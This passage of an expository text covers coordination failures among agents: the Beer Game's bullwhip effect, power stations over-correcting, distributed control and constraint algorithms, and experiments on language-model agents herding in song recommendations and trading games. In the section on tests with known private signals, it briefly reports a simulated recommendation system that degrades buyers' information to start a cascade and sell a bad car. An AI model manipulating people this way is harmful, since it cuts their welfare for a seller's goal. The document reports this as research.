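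Averaging over more periods can reduce the distortion more than sharing demand data. If all four stages averaged over ten periods instead of five and shared nothing, the exact ratio at the factory would be about 6.3. Halving *L* instead would have the same effect, since only the ratio of *L* to *p* matters. With ten periods and shared demand data, the factory's ratio would be 3.9. But a longer average reacts more slowly when demand changes. In this model underlying demand never changes, so the retailer is mistaking noise for a real change. It is therefore less rational than the buyer in Lee and colleagues' model, whose forecasts are correct.

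A wholesaler that knew the retailer's equation could also work out the retailer's sales from its orders, given enough history. Here, knowing the equation is as good as seeing the sales data, but no better, and the swings caused by everyone's stock adjustments would remain.

### Players who forget what they have ordered

Sterman blames the players for the effect. He collected records of 48 Beer Games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable bookkeeping. The 44 players in those games were MIT students and business executives, who each bet $1 on their team. Teams averaged $2,028 in costs, and orders grew more variable at every stage.

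| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (average) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |

To find out how the players decided, Sterman fitted a simple rule to each one's orders:

order = expected demand + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × goods on order)

Here *α* is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and *β* is the share of goods already on order that the player takes into account. A player with *β* = 0 keeps ordering more to fill the same gap because the earlier orders haven't arrived yet. The average *β* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order. The average *α* was 0.26, so the rule in the trace above closes the gap at a realistic speed, although it ignores goods on order.

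One factory manager tried to close about two-thirds of the gap between actual and desired stock every week, but ignored beer already in production. Production takes three weeks, so the manager ordered most of the missing beer three times. Orders peaked at 50 cases in weeks 18 and 19, and stock later reached 69 cases.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that climbed to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed fickle customers for swings that their own team had created, and some refused to believe the true figures.

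Lee and colleagues accept that players neglect goods on order, but they doubt that this fully explains the distortion. The players don't know the pattern of demand, so they are right to treat a rise in orders as information about it, and the delays would amplify even a sensible reaction. Sterman's best evidence against this is a benchmark he made by simulating the game with his own rule, using only information that a player would have. The best version cost just $204, but he chose its settings by searching for those that did best against this particular demand pattern, with all four stages using the same ones. No player could have known those settings in advance. The benchmark shows that good results were possible with local information, but it's a harsh standard for judging whether someone played sensibly.

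Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ran the game without the four rational causes. They told all the players that customers were equally likely to want any number of cases from 0 to 8 each week, and left this on the board throughout, so there was nothing to forecast. The rules excluded the other three causes. The best policy was to pass on each incoming order unchanged. Yet among 11 teams of business students, the variance of orders increased at 27 of the 33 steps up the supply chain. All 44 players gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock, on average only about an eighth as much. Five teams of logistics professionals, in a less formal version, also amplified orders at most steps.

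Rational buyers can create a bullwhip, and real people create one even when they have no rational reason to. If capable agents stopped neglecting goods on order, they would no longer create a bullwhip by mistake, but rational ordering could still create one.

### Showing everyone the stock

In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue gave 11 new teams a live chart of the stock and backlog at all four stages, so players could see when a supplier was about to run out or a customer was about to place a large order. The median variance of a player's orders fell from 17.3 to 13.2, with most of the benefit at the distributors and factories. The variance still increased at 69% of the steps, and 42 of the 44 players still gave too little weight to goods on order. The chart seems to have helped the upper stages prepare for swings in orders from below without correcting the habit that caused them.

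The statistical evidence for this improvement is weaker than it first appeared. Croson and Donohue reported a p-value of 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 3% of the time. They described the test as two-tailed, which counts differences in either direction, but 0.028 is the one-tailed figure. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues repeated the experiment with many more players and noted in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* that the two-tailed value is 0.056.

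| | Players | Median variance, stock hidden | Median variance, stock shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Minnesota | 88 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 0.056 |
| Replication, UT Dallas | 260 | 20.5 | 17.6 | 0.221 |
| Replication, UW-Madison | 224 | 30.9 | 19.8 | 0.048 |

Katok and colleagues call the result a partial replication. Both new samples included some players whose orders swung so wildly that the averages were meaningless, but removing those players by various methods didn't change the conclusion. Croson and Donohue point out in *Response to Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* that some of the Dallas students played from home, while everyone in Madison and in the original study sat in one room. They suggest that being together may reassure players that the others are informed and paying attention.

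That may be right, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it. The analysis also treats each player as an independent observation, but the four players on a team influence one another's orders, so all three p-values are probably too low. The difference went in the same direction at all three sites, so showing everyone the stock probably helps a little.

### When there is nothing left to know about demand

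*Order Stability in Supply Chains*, by Croson, Donohue and colleagues, removed uncertainty about demand altogether. Customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. The experimenters announced this publicly, tested the players on it and kept it on their screens. The game began with no stock, no backlog and 4 cases moving through every stage. If everyone had ordered 4 cases a week, the total cost would have been zero.

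None of the ten teams stayed close to that. The median team's costs were $9,151. Even with two extreme teams excluded, the factories' highest weekly orders averaged 215 cases, and one factory ordered 500. About 72% of the players ordered something other than 4 cases before anything had gone wrong for them, usually more, and usually in the first week. Some explained afterwards that they knew 4 was the right number but didn't trust their teammates to order it, so they wanted a few spare cases. Because there was no stock anywhere in the chain, the next player couldn't fill those extra orders right away, and they went into that player's backlog.

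Croson and colleagues call this coordination risk, which arises when a result depends on several people's decisions and nobody can be sure what rules the others follow. These players knew everything about demand but didn't know one another's decision rules. The researchers ran three more versions of the game to test whether this uncertainty caused the swings.

| Version | Median standard deviation of orders |
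|---|---|
| Constant demand, announced | 15.7 |
| Best ordering rule also announced | 5.4 |
| Other three stages run by programs that follow the rule | 1.7 |
| Constant demand, but 12 cases in stock at the start | 3.8 |

The third version isn't directly comparable with the others, because a human player surrounded by perfect programs never receives an erratic order. The fairest comparison is with human retailers, who always face steady demand. Their figure was 3.9 in the first version and 2.5 in the second. The drop from 3.9 to the third version's 1.7 is statistically significant, but the drop from 2.5 to 1.7 is not. Once players knew the best rule, guaranteeing that others would follow it made little detectable difference.

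There are other reasons to think distrust is only part of the explanation. Announcing the best rule told players what to do themselves as well as what their teammates should do, so the improvement may owe as much to instruction as to trust. And when programs ran the other three stages, 69% of the players still departed from 4 cases when nothing had prompted them to, almost as many as before. These players had no unreliable teammates to protect themselves against. Players in all four versions also neglected goods on order, but they seem to have reacted less strongly to shortages in the last three. The typical player tried to close about half the gap each week in the first version and about a quarter in the others, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

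The fourth version is the most practical. A starting stock of 12 cases gave everyone time to absorb a surprise without panicking, though it didn't make teammates more predictable. Median costs fell to $1,890, even though the team had to pay for the extra stock. This remedy doesn't require teammates to talk, and it suits goods that are cheap to store better than perishable or custom-made ones.

### How common the effect is outside the laboratory

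The nappy and printer cases show that the bullwhip effect occurs in real supply chains, but companies and researchers tend to write up striking cases, and broader data are more mixed. Croson and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, which found the effect most often among wholesalers and in industries without strong seasons. One likely reason for the seasonal difference is that a firm expecting a Christmas peak has good reason to build up stock in advance, which makes its production steadier than its sales.

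Sterman looked for the same pattern across the American economy from 1947 to 1987. The standard deviation of output around its long-run trend was 6.2% for consumer goods, 6.3% for intermediate goods and 10% for materials, so nearly all the increase came between intermediate goods and materials. The comparison is loose because materials producers supply consumer-goods makers along with builders and machine makers, which have booms and slumps of their own.

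The answer also depends on the period over which researchers total the orders, as Chen and Lee showed in 2011. If a shop sells 100 units a week and orders 400 every fourth week, its orders look steady in four-weekly totals. Its supplier still faces a bullwhip, because it has to supply 400 units in one week and none in the next three.

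## Simultaneous correction: when every agent reacts to the others' last decision

Even with constant demand, the Beer Game players had to cope with delays and backlogs. In a simpler example, the agents face neither and still fail, even though they all want the same thing and can see everything the others have done.

### Filling the same gap three times

Several power stations on an island together have to supply 10 units of electricity. Their operators all want to minimise one joint cost, which penalises any shortfall or surplus and also rises as stations run harder:

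cost = (total − 10)² + 0.1 × (sum of the squared outputs)

In each round, every operator looks at what the other stations produced last time and picks the output that would be best if they did the same again. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives

output = (10 − the others' total) / 1.1

so each operator fills about 91% of the gap that the others left. The best arrangement for *n* stations is 10/(*n* + 0.1) units each, which is 4.76 for two stations and 3.23 for three.

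Suppose three stations start from zero. Each operator sees a gap of 10 units and produces 9.09, expecting the joint cost to fall from 100 to about 9. But all three do this at once, so the total is 27.3 units and the cost rises to 323. In the next round, each operator sees the other two producing a combined 18.2 units and shuts down. This leaves the island without power, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

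Starting closer to the right answer doesn't help. If every output is too high by *e*, each operator sees a surplus of (*n* − 1)*e* from the others and cuts its own output to (*n* − 1)*e*/1.1 below the right level. Each round therefore multiplies the error by −(*n* − 1)/1.1. With two stations the multiplier is −0.91, so the outputs swing above and below the right level, and the error takes about seven rounds to halve. With three it is −1.82, and the swings grow until the stations hit zero output.

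Clever operators could avoid this. The stations are identical and everyone knows the cost formula, so all three operators could calculate 3.23 and choose it immediately if they trusted one another to do the same. Part of the trouble in this version is a naive rule that more capable agents might drop. But suppose the third station is old, with a running-cost coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and only its operator knows this. The best outputs are now 4.35, 4.35 and 0.87, and the other two operators can't calculate them, however capable they are.

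### Sending the rule instead of the choice

The operators could instead send their response rules. Each rule here is a straight line, so two numbers describe it completely. The intercept *a* is the station's output if the others produce nothing, and the slope *b* is the change in its output for each extra unit the others produce. A new station has an intercept of 9.09 and a slope of −0.91. The old one has an intercept of 6.67 and a slope of −0.67.

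The group needs outputs that satisfy all three rules at the same time. If *T* is the total and *x* is one station's output, the others produce *T* − *x*, so

*x* = *a* + *b*(*T* − *x*), or *x* = (*a* + *bT*)/(1 + *b*)

This gives 100 − 10*T* for each new station and 20 − 2*T* for the old one. Adding the three outputs gives *T* = 220 − 22*T*, so *T* is 9.57 and the outputs are 4.35, 4.35 and 0.87. Anyone who has the rules can do this calculation once, and nobody has to try a bad output first.

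The operators could get much of the benefit without slopes, though. They could damp their corrections, each moving only part of the way towards its preferred output, or they could take turns. The table compares these methods for three identical stations that start from zero. Each station moves once in a round of turn-taking.

| Method | Cost after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
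| All correct fully at once | 323 | 100 | 100 |
| All correct a third of the way | 3.58 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Stations take turns | 8.33 | 7.07 | 3.61 |
| Operators exchange response rules | 3.23 | 3.23 | 3.23 |

Damping stops the swings almost as well as exchanging rules does, but slopes matter more for dividing up the work. If one station starts by producing all 10 units, the total is nearly right but the split is poor, and the cost is 10. Damping each correction to a third of its full size still leaves the cost at 6.83 after ten rounds, because each operator sees hardly any gap to fill. Taking turns lowers the cost to 3.61 in ten rounds, and exchanging rules lowers it to 3.23 immediately.

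Slopes also show how much damping the group needs. Three stations settle if each corrects less than 71% of the way, but with ten stations the limit falls to 22%. Operators who don't know how strongly the others react have to guess how much to damp, and a cautious guess makes the group slower to settle.

An operator might try to infer the others' slopes from their past choices, since two points determine a line. But in the cycle above, a station cut its output by 9.09 when the others' total rose by 18.2, which suggests a slope of −0.5. The true slope is −0.91, and the estimate is wrong because the station couldn't cut its output below zero. If all three operators relied on the inferred slope, they would produce 13.6 units in total.

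### When nobody can improve the result alone

The island's operators form what economists call a team, a group whose members share a goal but may have different information. Marschak and Radner, in *Economic Theory of Teams*, studied how to provide information efficiently to such a group. A central idea in team theory is person-by-person optimality. A set of decisions is person-by-person optimal if no agent can improve the team's result by changing only its own decision. (When agents have private signals, the definition applies to their rules for acting on those signals, and to the average result.)

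Outputs of 3.23 units at three identical stations are person-by-person optimal, and they are also the best the team can do. The two don't always coincide. Suppose two warehouses belonging to one firm each choose a pallet size, and the firm saves money only if the sizes match:

| Savings | B uses small pallets | B uses large pallets |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses small pallets** | 6 | 0 |
| **A uses large pallets** | 0 | 10 |

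If both use small pallets, the firm would lose 6 if either switched alone, so they keep using small pallets and miss out on the extra 4. If they start with different sizes and both correct at the same time, they swap sizes and still don't match, like the delivery firms that kept switching between the north and south roads.

Response rules don't solve the pallet problem, because each warehouse's rule is "use whatever size the other one uses", and both matching arrangements satisfy it. The managers need someone to propose large pallets, and since they want the same thing, one ordinary message would be enough.

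The power stations can't get stuck in this way because their joint cost is convex, which means roughly that a plan halfway between two others never costs more than the average of the two. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) sets out a theorem of Radner's for this case. If the cost is convex and smooth in the agents' decisions, and some technical conditions hold, decision rules that no agent can improve by a small change of its own are optimal for the whole team. Yüksel and Saldi point out that a large class of team problems under uncertainty is not convex, so the theorem does not cover them.

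### Controllers that exchange their plans

Chemical engineers face the stations' problem in real plants. Many plants use model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of adjustments, makes the first one, and then plans again with fresh measurements. A large plant may have several controllers, each in charge of one section, with heat and materials flowing between the sections. Before acting, the controllers can send each other their planned adjustments and revise them, perhaps many times.

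In *Stability and optimality of distributed model predictive control*, Venkat, Rawlings and Wright simulated a plant with two interacting sections. When each controller optimised for its own section's goal and received only the other's plan, the plans never settled. The researchers stopped the exchange after 100 revisions, and the resulting control made the plant unstable. They then gave both controllers the same goal, a weighted sum of the two sections' objectives. One revision was enough to stabilise the plant, with performance comparable to a single central controller's.

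The cooperative scheme changes the step size as well as the goal, because each of its *M* controllers moves only 1/*M* of the way from its old plan to its new one. This is the same damping as in the table above. With a shared convex quadratic cost, full corrections by two controllers would eventually settle, as they do for two power stations. With three or more controllers they might not, so a shared goal alone does not always make the corrections settle. Venkat and colleagues use both convexity and the averaging of plans to prove that the plantwide cost never rises from one revision to the next.

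The cooperative controllers also have more information. To minimise the whole plant's cost, each controller must know the other sections' objectives and how its own actions affect those sections. The researchers recommend their method for systems whose parts belong to different organisations, but those organisations would have to disclose their cost functions or at least agree on a common one.

Exchanging plans isn't always harmful when agents' goals differ. In *Cooperative distributed model predictive control*, Stewart, Venkat and colleagues (2010) simulated two reactors and a separator, each with its own controller, and changed the product's target concentration.

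| Control method | Cost | Loss compared with central control |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller | 1.76 | – |
| Shared goal, 10 revisions | 1.94 | 10% |
| Shared goal, 1 revision | 3.12 | 77% |
| Plans exchanged, separate goals | 4.69 | 166% |
| No exchange | 185 | about 10,400% |

In this plant, exchanging plans removed most of the loss even though each controller still had its own goal. The outcome depends on how strongly the sections affect one another and how much their goals conflict. Pannocchia (2019), in *Distributed Model Predictive Control*, notes that such exchanges are not generally guaranteed to settle.

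Agents with a shared goal and a convex cost can still reach a poor result if they also share a limit. Suppose two factories may use 10 units of water between them. Factory A uses 8 and factory B uses 2, but an extra unit is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. B can't use more without breaking the limit, and if A alone used less, the joint value would fall. So neither changes its use, although shifting water from A to B would raise the joint value. Stewart and colleagues point out that their basic scheme is stable but suboptimal in such cases. To remedy this, they let each controller plan the whole division of the shared resource instead of only its own part.

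### Sending a table of every possibility

Choices such as pallet sizes, meeting times or radio channels don't come in small steps, so agents can't move a third of the way towards a better one. Computer scientists study these cases as distributed constraint optimisation problems, in which each agent picks from a finite list and the total penalty depends on how the picks combine.

In a simple method called the Maximum Gain Message algorithm (MGM), each agent sends its current choice to its neighbours, meaning the agents whose costs depend on that choice. It then calculates how much it could gain by changing alone and sends them that figure. An agent changes only if its gain is the largest in its neighbourhood. This prevents neighbours from correcting at the same moment, but two warehouses with small pallets would each report no gain from changing alone, so neither would change. The survey *Distributed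 Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016) notes that MGM does not guarantee the quality of its result.

In the Distributed Stochastic Algorithm, agents leave their moves partly to chance instead of comparing gains. This can get them out of a poor arrangement, but too many may move at once. In experiments that resembled colouring a map so that neighbouring areas differ, *Distributed stochastic search and distributed breakout* found that the quality of the solutions dropped abruptly once the amount of parallel action passed a threshold. The power stations have a similar threshold in how far each can safely correct.

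In *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*, Petcu and Faltings instead had agents send far more than their choices. Their algorithm, DPOP, first arranges the agents in a tree. Starting from the leaves, each agent sends its parent a table of the best result its whole branch could achieve for each choice the parent might make. The root agent adds up the tables it receives and picks its best option, and the decisions then pass back down the tree.

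In the warehouse example, B would send A a table with two entries: 6 if A uses small pallets and 10 if A uses large ones. A picks large pallets, and B does the same. The table works where the response rule failed because it includes what each option is worth to the team, as well as what B would do.

DPOP always finds the best solution, and the number of messages grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, but the tables can become very large. If a branch's best result depends on the choices of several agents further up, its table needs an entry for every combination of those choices. If each agent has eight options, a table needs 8 entries to cover one agent, 64 to cover two and 262,144 to cover six. The problem's induced width is the largest number of agents that any one table must cover, and the size of the largest table grows exponentially with it.

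Petcu and Faltings tested DPOP on scheduling meetings in organisations with a hierarchy of departments and eight possible time slots.

| Agents | Meetings | Messages | Entries in the largest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 95 | 512 |
| 40 | 15 | 109 | 4,096 |
| 70 | 34 | 267 | about 32,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 373 | about 256,000 |
| 200 | 101 | 610 | about 256,000 |

Doubling the number of agents from 100 to 200 didn't enlarge the biggest table, because the size depends on how tangled the connections are, and not directly on how many agents there are. A ring of any length has an induced width of only 2. (Petcu and Faltings add that many of the largest tables probably stayed inside a single agent, which had several meetings of its own to fit together.)

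DPOP is poorly suited to the power stations, since every station's output affects the value of every other's. If ten stations could each choose a whole number of units from 0 to 10, the largest table would have 11⁹ entries, about 2.4 billion. When the operators sent straight-line rules instead, two numbers per station were enough. Full tables are so large because they make no assumptions about how the agents' choices interact.

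### Gradients and prices as short messages

When costs have a simple shape, agents can often coordinate with far less than a full table. One useful message is a gradient, the rate at which the joint cost changes as one agent changes its decision. If station A's gradient is −2, a small increase in its output lowers the joint cost by about 2 per unit. The gradient differs from the slope of a response rule, which describes how an agent's decision changes when its conditions change.

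A gradient gives the direction of improvement but not how far to go. The operators reach the best outputs if they take small enough steps downhill, but they overshoot together as before if the steps are too large. Gradients also let them recognise the best plan when they reach it. Venkat and colleagues show that, with a convex cost and separate limits on each agent, a plan is optimal exactly when no agent, checking its own gradient, can find an improving move within its limits.

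Prices can summarize the situation even further. Suppose a coordinator on the island with two new stations and one old one offers a price *p* for each unit of electricity. Each operator raises output until the cost of producing a little more equals the price, which means 5*p* units from a new station and *p* from the old one. At the right price, 0.87, each new station produces 4.35 units and the old one produces 0.87, which are the best outputs. An operator who knows this price doesn't need to know how many other stations there are or what they cost to run.

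The coordinator still has to find the price. One natural rule is to set it to the value of one more unit, 2 × (10 − total), using the last total. But the stations together supply 11 more units each time the price rises by 1, so every round multiplies the error by −22. Changing the price in small steps avoids this but takes longer. If the operators also report how their output responds to the price, the coordinator can solve *p* = 2 × (10 − 11*p*) and find the price immediately. *Coalitional Control* (2025), a review of how groups of controllers cooperate, lists both prices and sensitivities among the quantities controllers exchange.

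A price can also settle the factories' dispute over water. At 2 per unit, A would give up a unit worth 1 to it, and B would buy a unit worth 3 to it. However, Stewart and colleagues note that one price-based scheme for chemical plants yields no usable plan until the prices stop changing. Before then, the factories might plan to use a total of 14 units when only 10 exist. Stewart and colleagues' own method gives a workable plan after every revision, so the controllers can stop when time runs out.

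These short messages require assumptions that full tables don't. Decisions have to be numbers that can change in small steps, since a choice between a small pallet and a large one has no gradient. The agents also have to measure outcomes in the same unit, because adding one agent's gradient in pounds to another's in hours of delay gives a meaningless figure. Prices can coordinate agents with separate goals, but only if the agents take the price as given and don't misstate their responses to influence it.

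Convexity matters too. Suppose the best plan is to run two of three identical stations, each of which can produce either 5 units or nothing. Any price high enough to start one station starts all three, so the total is 0 or 15 unless the price leaves operators indifferent and they happen to split correctly. A sensitivity that an agent describes in words, such as "I would order somewhat more if demand rose", may meet none of these assumptions, so the guarantees from control theory don't automatically apply to it.

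## How language-model agents follow one another's choices

Power-station operators have to react to one another because their outputs add up. People's taste in music also depends heavily on what others have chosen, even though listeners don't need to react to one another. The sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed this in 2006 with an online experiment called Music Lab. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues ran a version of it with language-model agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026).

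### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

Music Lab offered its visitors 48 songs by unknown bands, which they could sample, rate and download. Each visitor joined one of nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, while in the independent world nobody saw what others had done. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so if a song became a hit in one world and flopped in another, the difference came from chance and copying. The sociologists ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid (weak influence) and then in a list with the most downloaded at the top (strong influence). Showing the download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, especially in the second experiment.

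Hashemi and colleagues used 48 new songs from Suno, a music-generating program, so that no model could know them from its training. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It looked through all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics without hearing the music, and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent began.

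The researchers ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models: one independent world of 1,440 agents, and eight worlds of 720 agents under each kind of influence. That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Every agent in a world ran on the same model.

The independent world shows what a model's agents choose when left alone. Divergence measures how far another world strays from it. If *p* is a song's share of the recommendations in a world with visible counts, and *q* is its share in the independent world, then

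divergence = sum over all songs of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

The divergence is zero when the shares match. If two songs split the recommendations evenly in the independent world and 90 to 10 in another, the divergence would be 0.37.

Unpredictability is the average gap between a song's shares in two worlds, taken over all songs and every pair of the eight worlds. To test for self-correction, the researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half. A world counts as self-correcting if its later ranking of songs is closer to the independent ranking than its earlier one.

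### How far the agents strayed

All 13 models departed from their independent choices when they could see the counts. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio is smaller under strong influence because people's divergence rose more steeply than the models' did when popular songs moved to the top. Some of that rise may be due to list position rather than popularity, since people favoured songs near the top even when the order was random, while most models picked fairly evenly from the whole list.

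Among the eight models that don't reason at length before answering, unpredictability averaged 0.029 under strong influence, compared with 0.003 in the independent worlds. These numbers are small because the average song gets only about 2% of the recommendations. An unpredictability of 0.029 means that about 70% of one world's recommendations would have to move to different songs to match another world's. For two random halves of an independent world, the figure is 7%.

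The five reasoning models herded less than the others, which diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Three of the reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence. Across all 13 models, those that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to diverge less. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably herd less on this task if the trend continues.

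The next table shows how well a song's share in the independent world predicted its popularity, and how well its share among the first 30 agents or people in the same world did. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| | Independent world, weak influence | Independent world, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
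| Reasoning models (average) | 0.738 | 0.689 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
| Other models (average) | 0.487 | 0.336 | 0.866 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents running Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, almost completely determined the outcome, and the songs' appeal hardly mattered. The high figures for reasoning models are less alarming, because early and late agents can agree simply because they prefer the same songs.

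In 15 of 16 cases, human worlds moved closer to the independent ranking between the first half and the second. The correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. The models' worlds moved in both directions, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A model whose worlds already match its independent ranking closely has little room to improve, so the lack of correction matters most for models whose worlds were far from that ranking. The models' worlds might also have corrected themselves in longer runs.

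The comparison with people is rough because the models read lyrics instead of listening, recommended songs instead of downloading them, and always sampled exactly four, while people chose how many to try. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark and say that a matched experiment with people is still needed. The comparisons among models are firmer, since every model had the same task. Lowering the randomness of the models' answers didn't reduce the herding. Letting agents sample 12 songs instead of four cut average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75.

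### Why this is herding and not a strict cascade

The song experiment can't show whether the agents rationally ignored private signals, as they would in a strict cascade, because the agents had no signals of known accuracy and there was no right answer. An agent that picks a popular song may not be making a mistake, since its task is to find songs to recommend to others and the counts are reasonable evidence of what others like.

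The agents' choices also kept some information. Popularity stayed positively correlated with independent appeal in every model, though only barely in some.

Much of the herding could come just from which songs the agents open. Each agent opens only four of the 48 songs and can't recommend the rest. If the counts merely lead agents to open popular songs, those songs will collect more recommendations even if every agent judges the lyrics on their merits. That would explain why sampling 12 songs helped. But the agents saw the counts again while judging the lyrics, so the counts may also have influenced their judgments, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

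### Tests with known private signals

Other researchers have given models private signals of known accuracy, which lets them calculate what a rational agent would do. In *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), agents decided in turn whether to buy a new car. Each saw the earlier decisions, a private message about the car, and how reliable that message was. The agents reacted too weakly to messages that agreed with their beliefs and too strongly to messages that contradicted them, so they needed stronger public evidence than a rational agent would before ignoring their private message.

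These agents therefore seem to have had some of the protection against cascades that a similar bias gives people.

Arghal and colleagues also studied what happens when someone else controls how informative the private messages are. Suppose earlier choices make it 65% likely that the car is good. A rational buyer whose message is 70% reliable will follow the message. If a recommendation system makes the message only 64% reliable, the buyer will ignore it and buy the car. The system can therefore start a cascade without falsifying any messages. In simulations where the car was bad and the system's goal was to sell it, such manipulation lowered buyers' welfare by 40 to 50%, both in the theoretical model and when language models played all the roles.

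Agents don't always favour their own evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models as doctors, lawyers and investment analysts. Each agent received one piece of private evidence and the opinions of one to three advisers, all equally reliable. The study estimated how much weight the agents gave each source, where 1 is the correct weight. In the medical and investment tasks, where each source was right about two-thirds of the time or slightly more, the agents gave every source too little weight. In the legal task, where each source was right only 55% of the time, they gave their own evidence a weight of 0.81 and the advisers more than 1.55.

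An agent with the legal-task weights would follow a single adviser even when its own evidence pointed the other way. If such agents chose in turn, every agent after the first would copy the first one's choice. The paper attributes the change to uncertainty, but it paired each level of reliability with a different scenario, so something about the legal setting might equally have made the agents defer.

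Agents can also fail to learn from one another because earlier choices give them no useful information. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran an experiment in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product with a delivery delay. Some know enough to calculate whether buying is worthwhile, and the others have to learn from those consumers' choices. Some models got even the simple calculation wrong, so later agents had misleading choices to interpret. No model reproduced all the human results.

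### Traders who ignore the crowd

The sharpest contrast with the song experiment comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), by the US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee. They gave four models a trading game that 32 finance professionals in London had played in an earlier study. In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and eight traders act in turn. Each sees the earlier trades, a price that moves with those trades, and a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

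Before learning its signal, each trader states what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. These answers show a cascade directly, because a trader in a cascade gives the same answer for both signals.

In the first version of the game, the price already reflects everything earlier trades reveal, so traders should always follow their own signals. In the second version, the price moves too slowly because the market maker who sets it doubts there is any news about the asset. The traders know there is news, so they should sometimes buy even after a bad signal.

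| Traders' plans | People, first version | Models, first version | People, second version | Models, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Trade with the majority regardless | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trade against the majority regardless | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Never trade | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
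| Other | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The models never herded, although herding would have been the best choice in 37% of their decisions in the second version. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it planned to sell after a bad one. Those values left out the earlier trades. With the trades included, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so selling at 62 after a bad signal would lose about 21 on average.

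The same neglect explains why some models traded against the majority in the first version. Once the price had fallen to about 16, an agent that still valued the asset at 30 after a bad signal would buy whether its signal was good or bad.

In a third version the price never moved, which made the game almost identical to the street of shopkeepers. The models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, although herding was the best choice in about a third of their decisions. Traders who do this earn less than they could, but their trades reveal everyone's evidence, which a strict cascade would have hidden. An observer could combine those trades to get a very accurate answer.

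The models started herding without retraining when the prompt specified when herding was optimal. They herded in 47% of their decisions in the second version, a little over half of the occasions when herding was optimal. Irrelevant details also affected their decisions. When a red signal meant good news and a green one meant bad news, they traded the wrong way on both signals in a quarter of their decisions.

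### Why the results differ

The disagreement probably comes more from the tasks than from how inclined models are to conform. In the trading game, the prompt gives the reliability of the private signal as a number the model can use directly in a calculation. The prompt also lists the earlier trades, but the model has to work out what they imply. In the song experiment, agents choosing which lyrics to read see only a title and a count for each song, and the count is the easiest thing to compare. In the test with doctors and lawyers, the prompt states how reliable the advisers are, and the models use their opinions. Models seem to rely on whatever information the prompt presents in a convenient form.

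*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) offers some support for this. It criticises an earlier test that told a model how many others had chosen each answer, partly because advanced models recognise this as a conformity experiment. When the researchers instead made the model infer the others' opinions from a discussion, herding decreased and sometimes disappeared. Real agents produced the counts in Hashemi and colleagues' study, which avoided one fault of the earlier test, but the counts were just as conspicuous.

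The results may also differ because the experiments used different models, and those in the trading game were older than many of those that judged songs. A good test would give the same models the same evidence and vary only how the prompt presents the earlier choices. Until someone runs that test, a low rate of herding in one task is weak evidence about the rate in another.

### Predicting a network from one agent

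Developers can query a language model as often as they like, so they can measure how it responds to other agents before putting thousands of copies together. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tried this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Each agent saw how many accounts it followed and how many of them had shared the post, and it decided again whenever more of them shared it.

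The researchers asked the model the same question 200 times for each combination of the two numbers and recorded how often it said yes. The answer depended on more than the proportion of contacts who had shared the post. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it. One that saw 20 of 100 share it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post.

An agent that declines gets another chance when the next contact shares, and the chances add up. If *f*₁ is the probability of sharing after one contact has shared, *f*₂ the probability after two, and so on, then

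chance of having shared after *m* contacts = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₘ)

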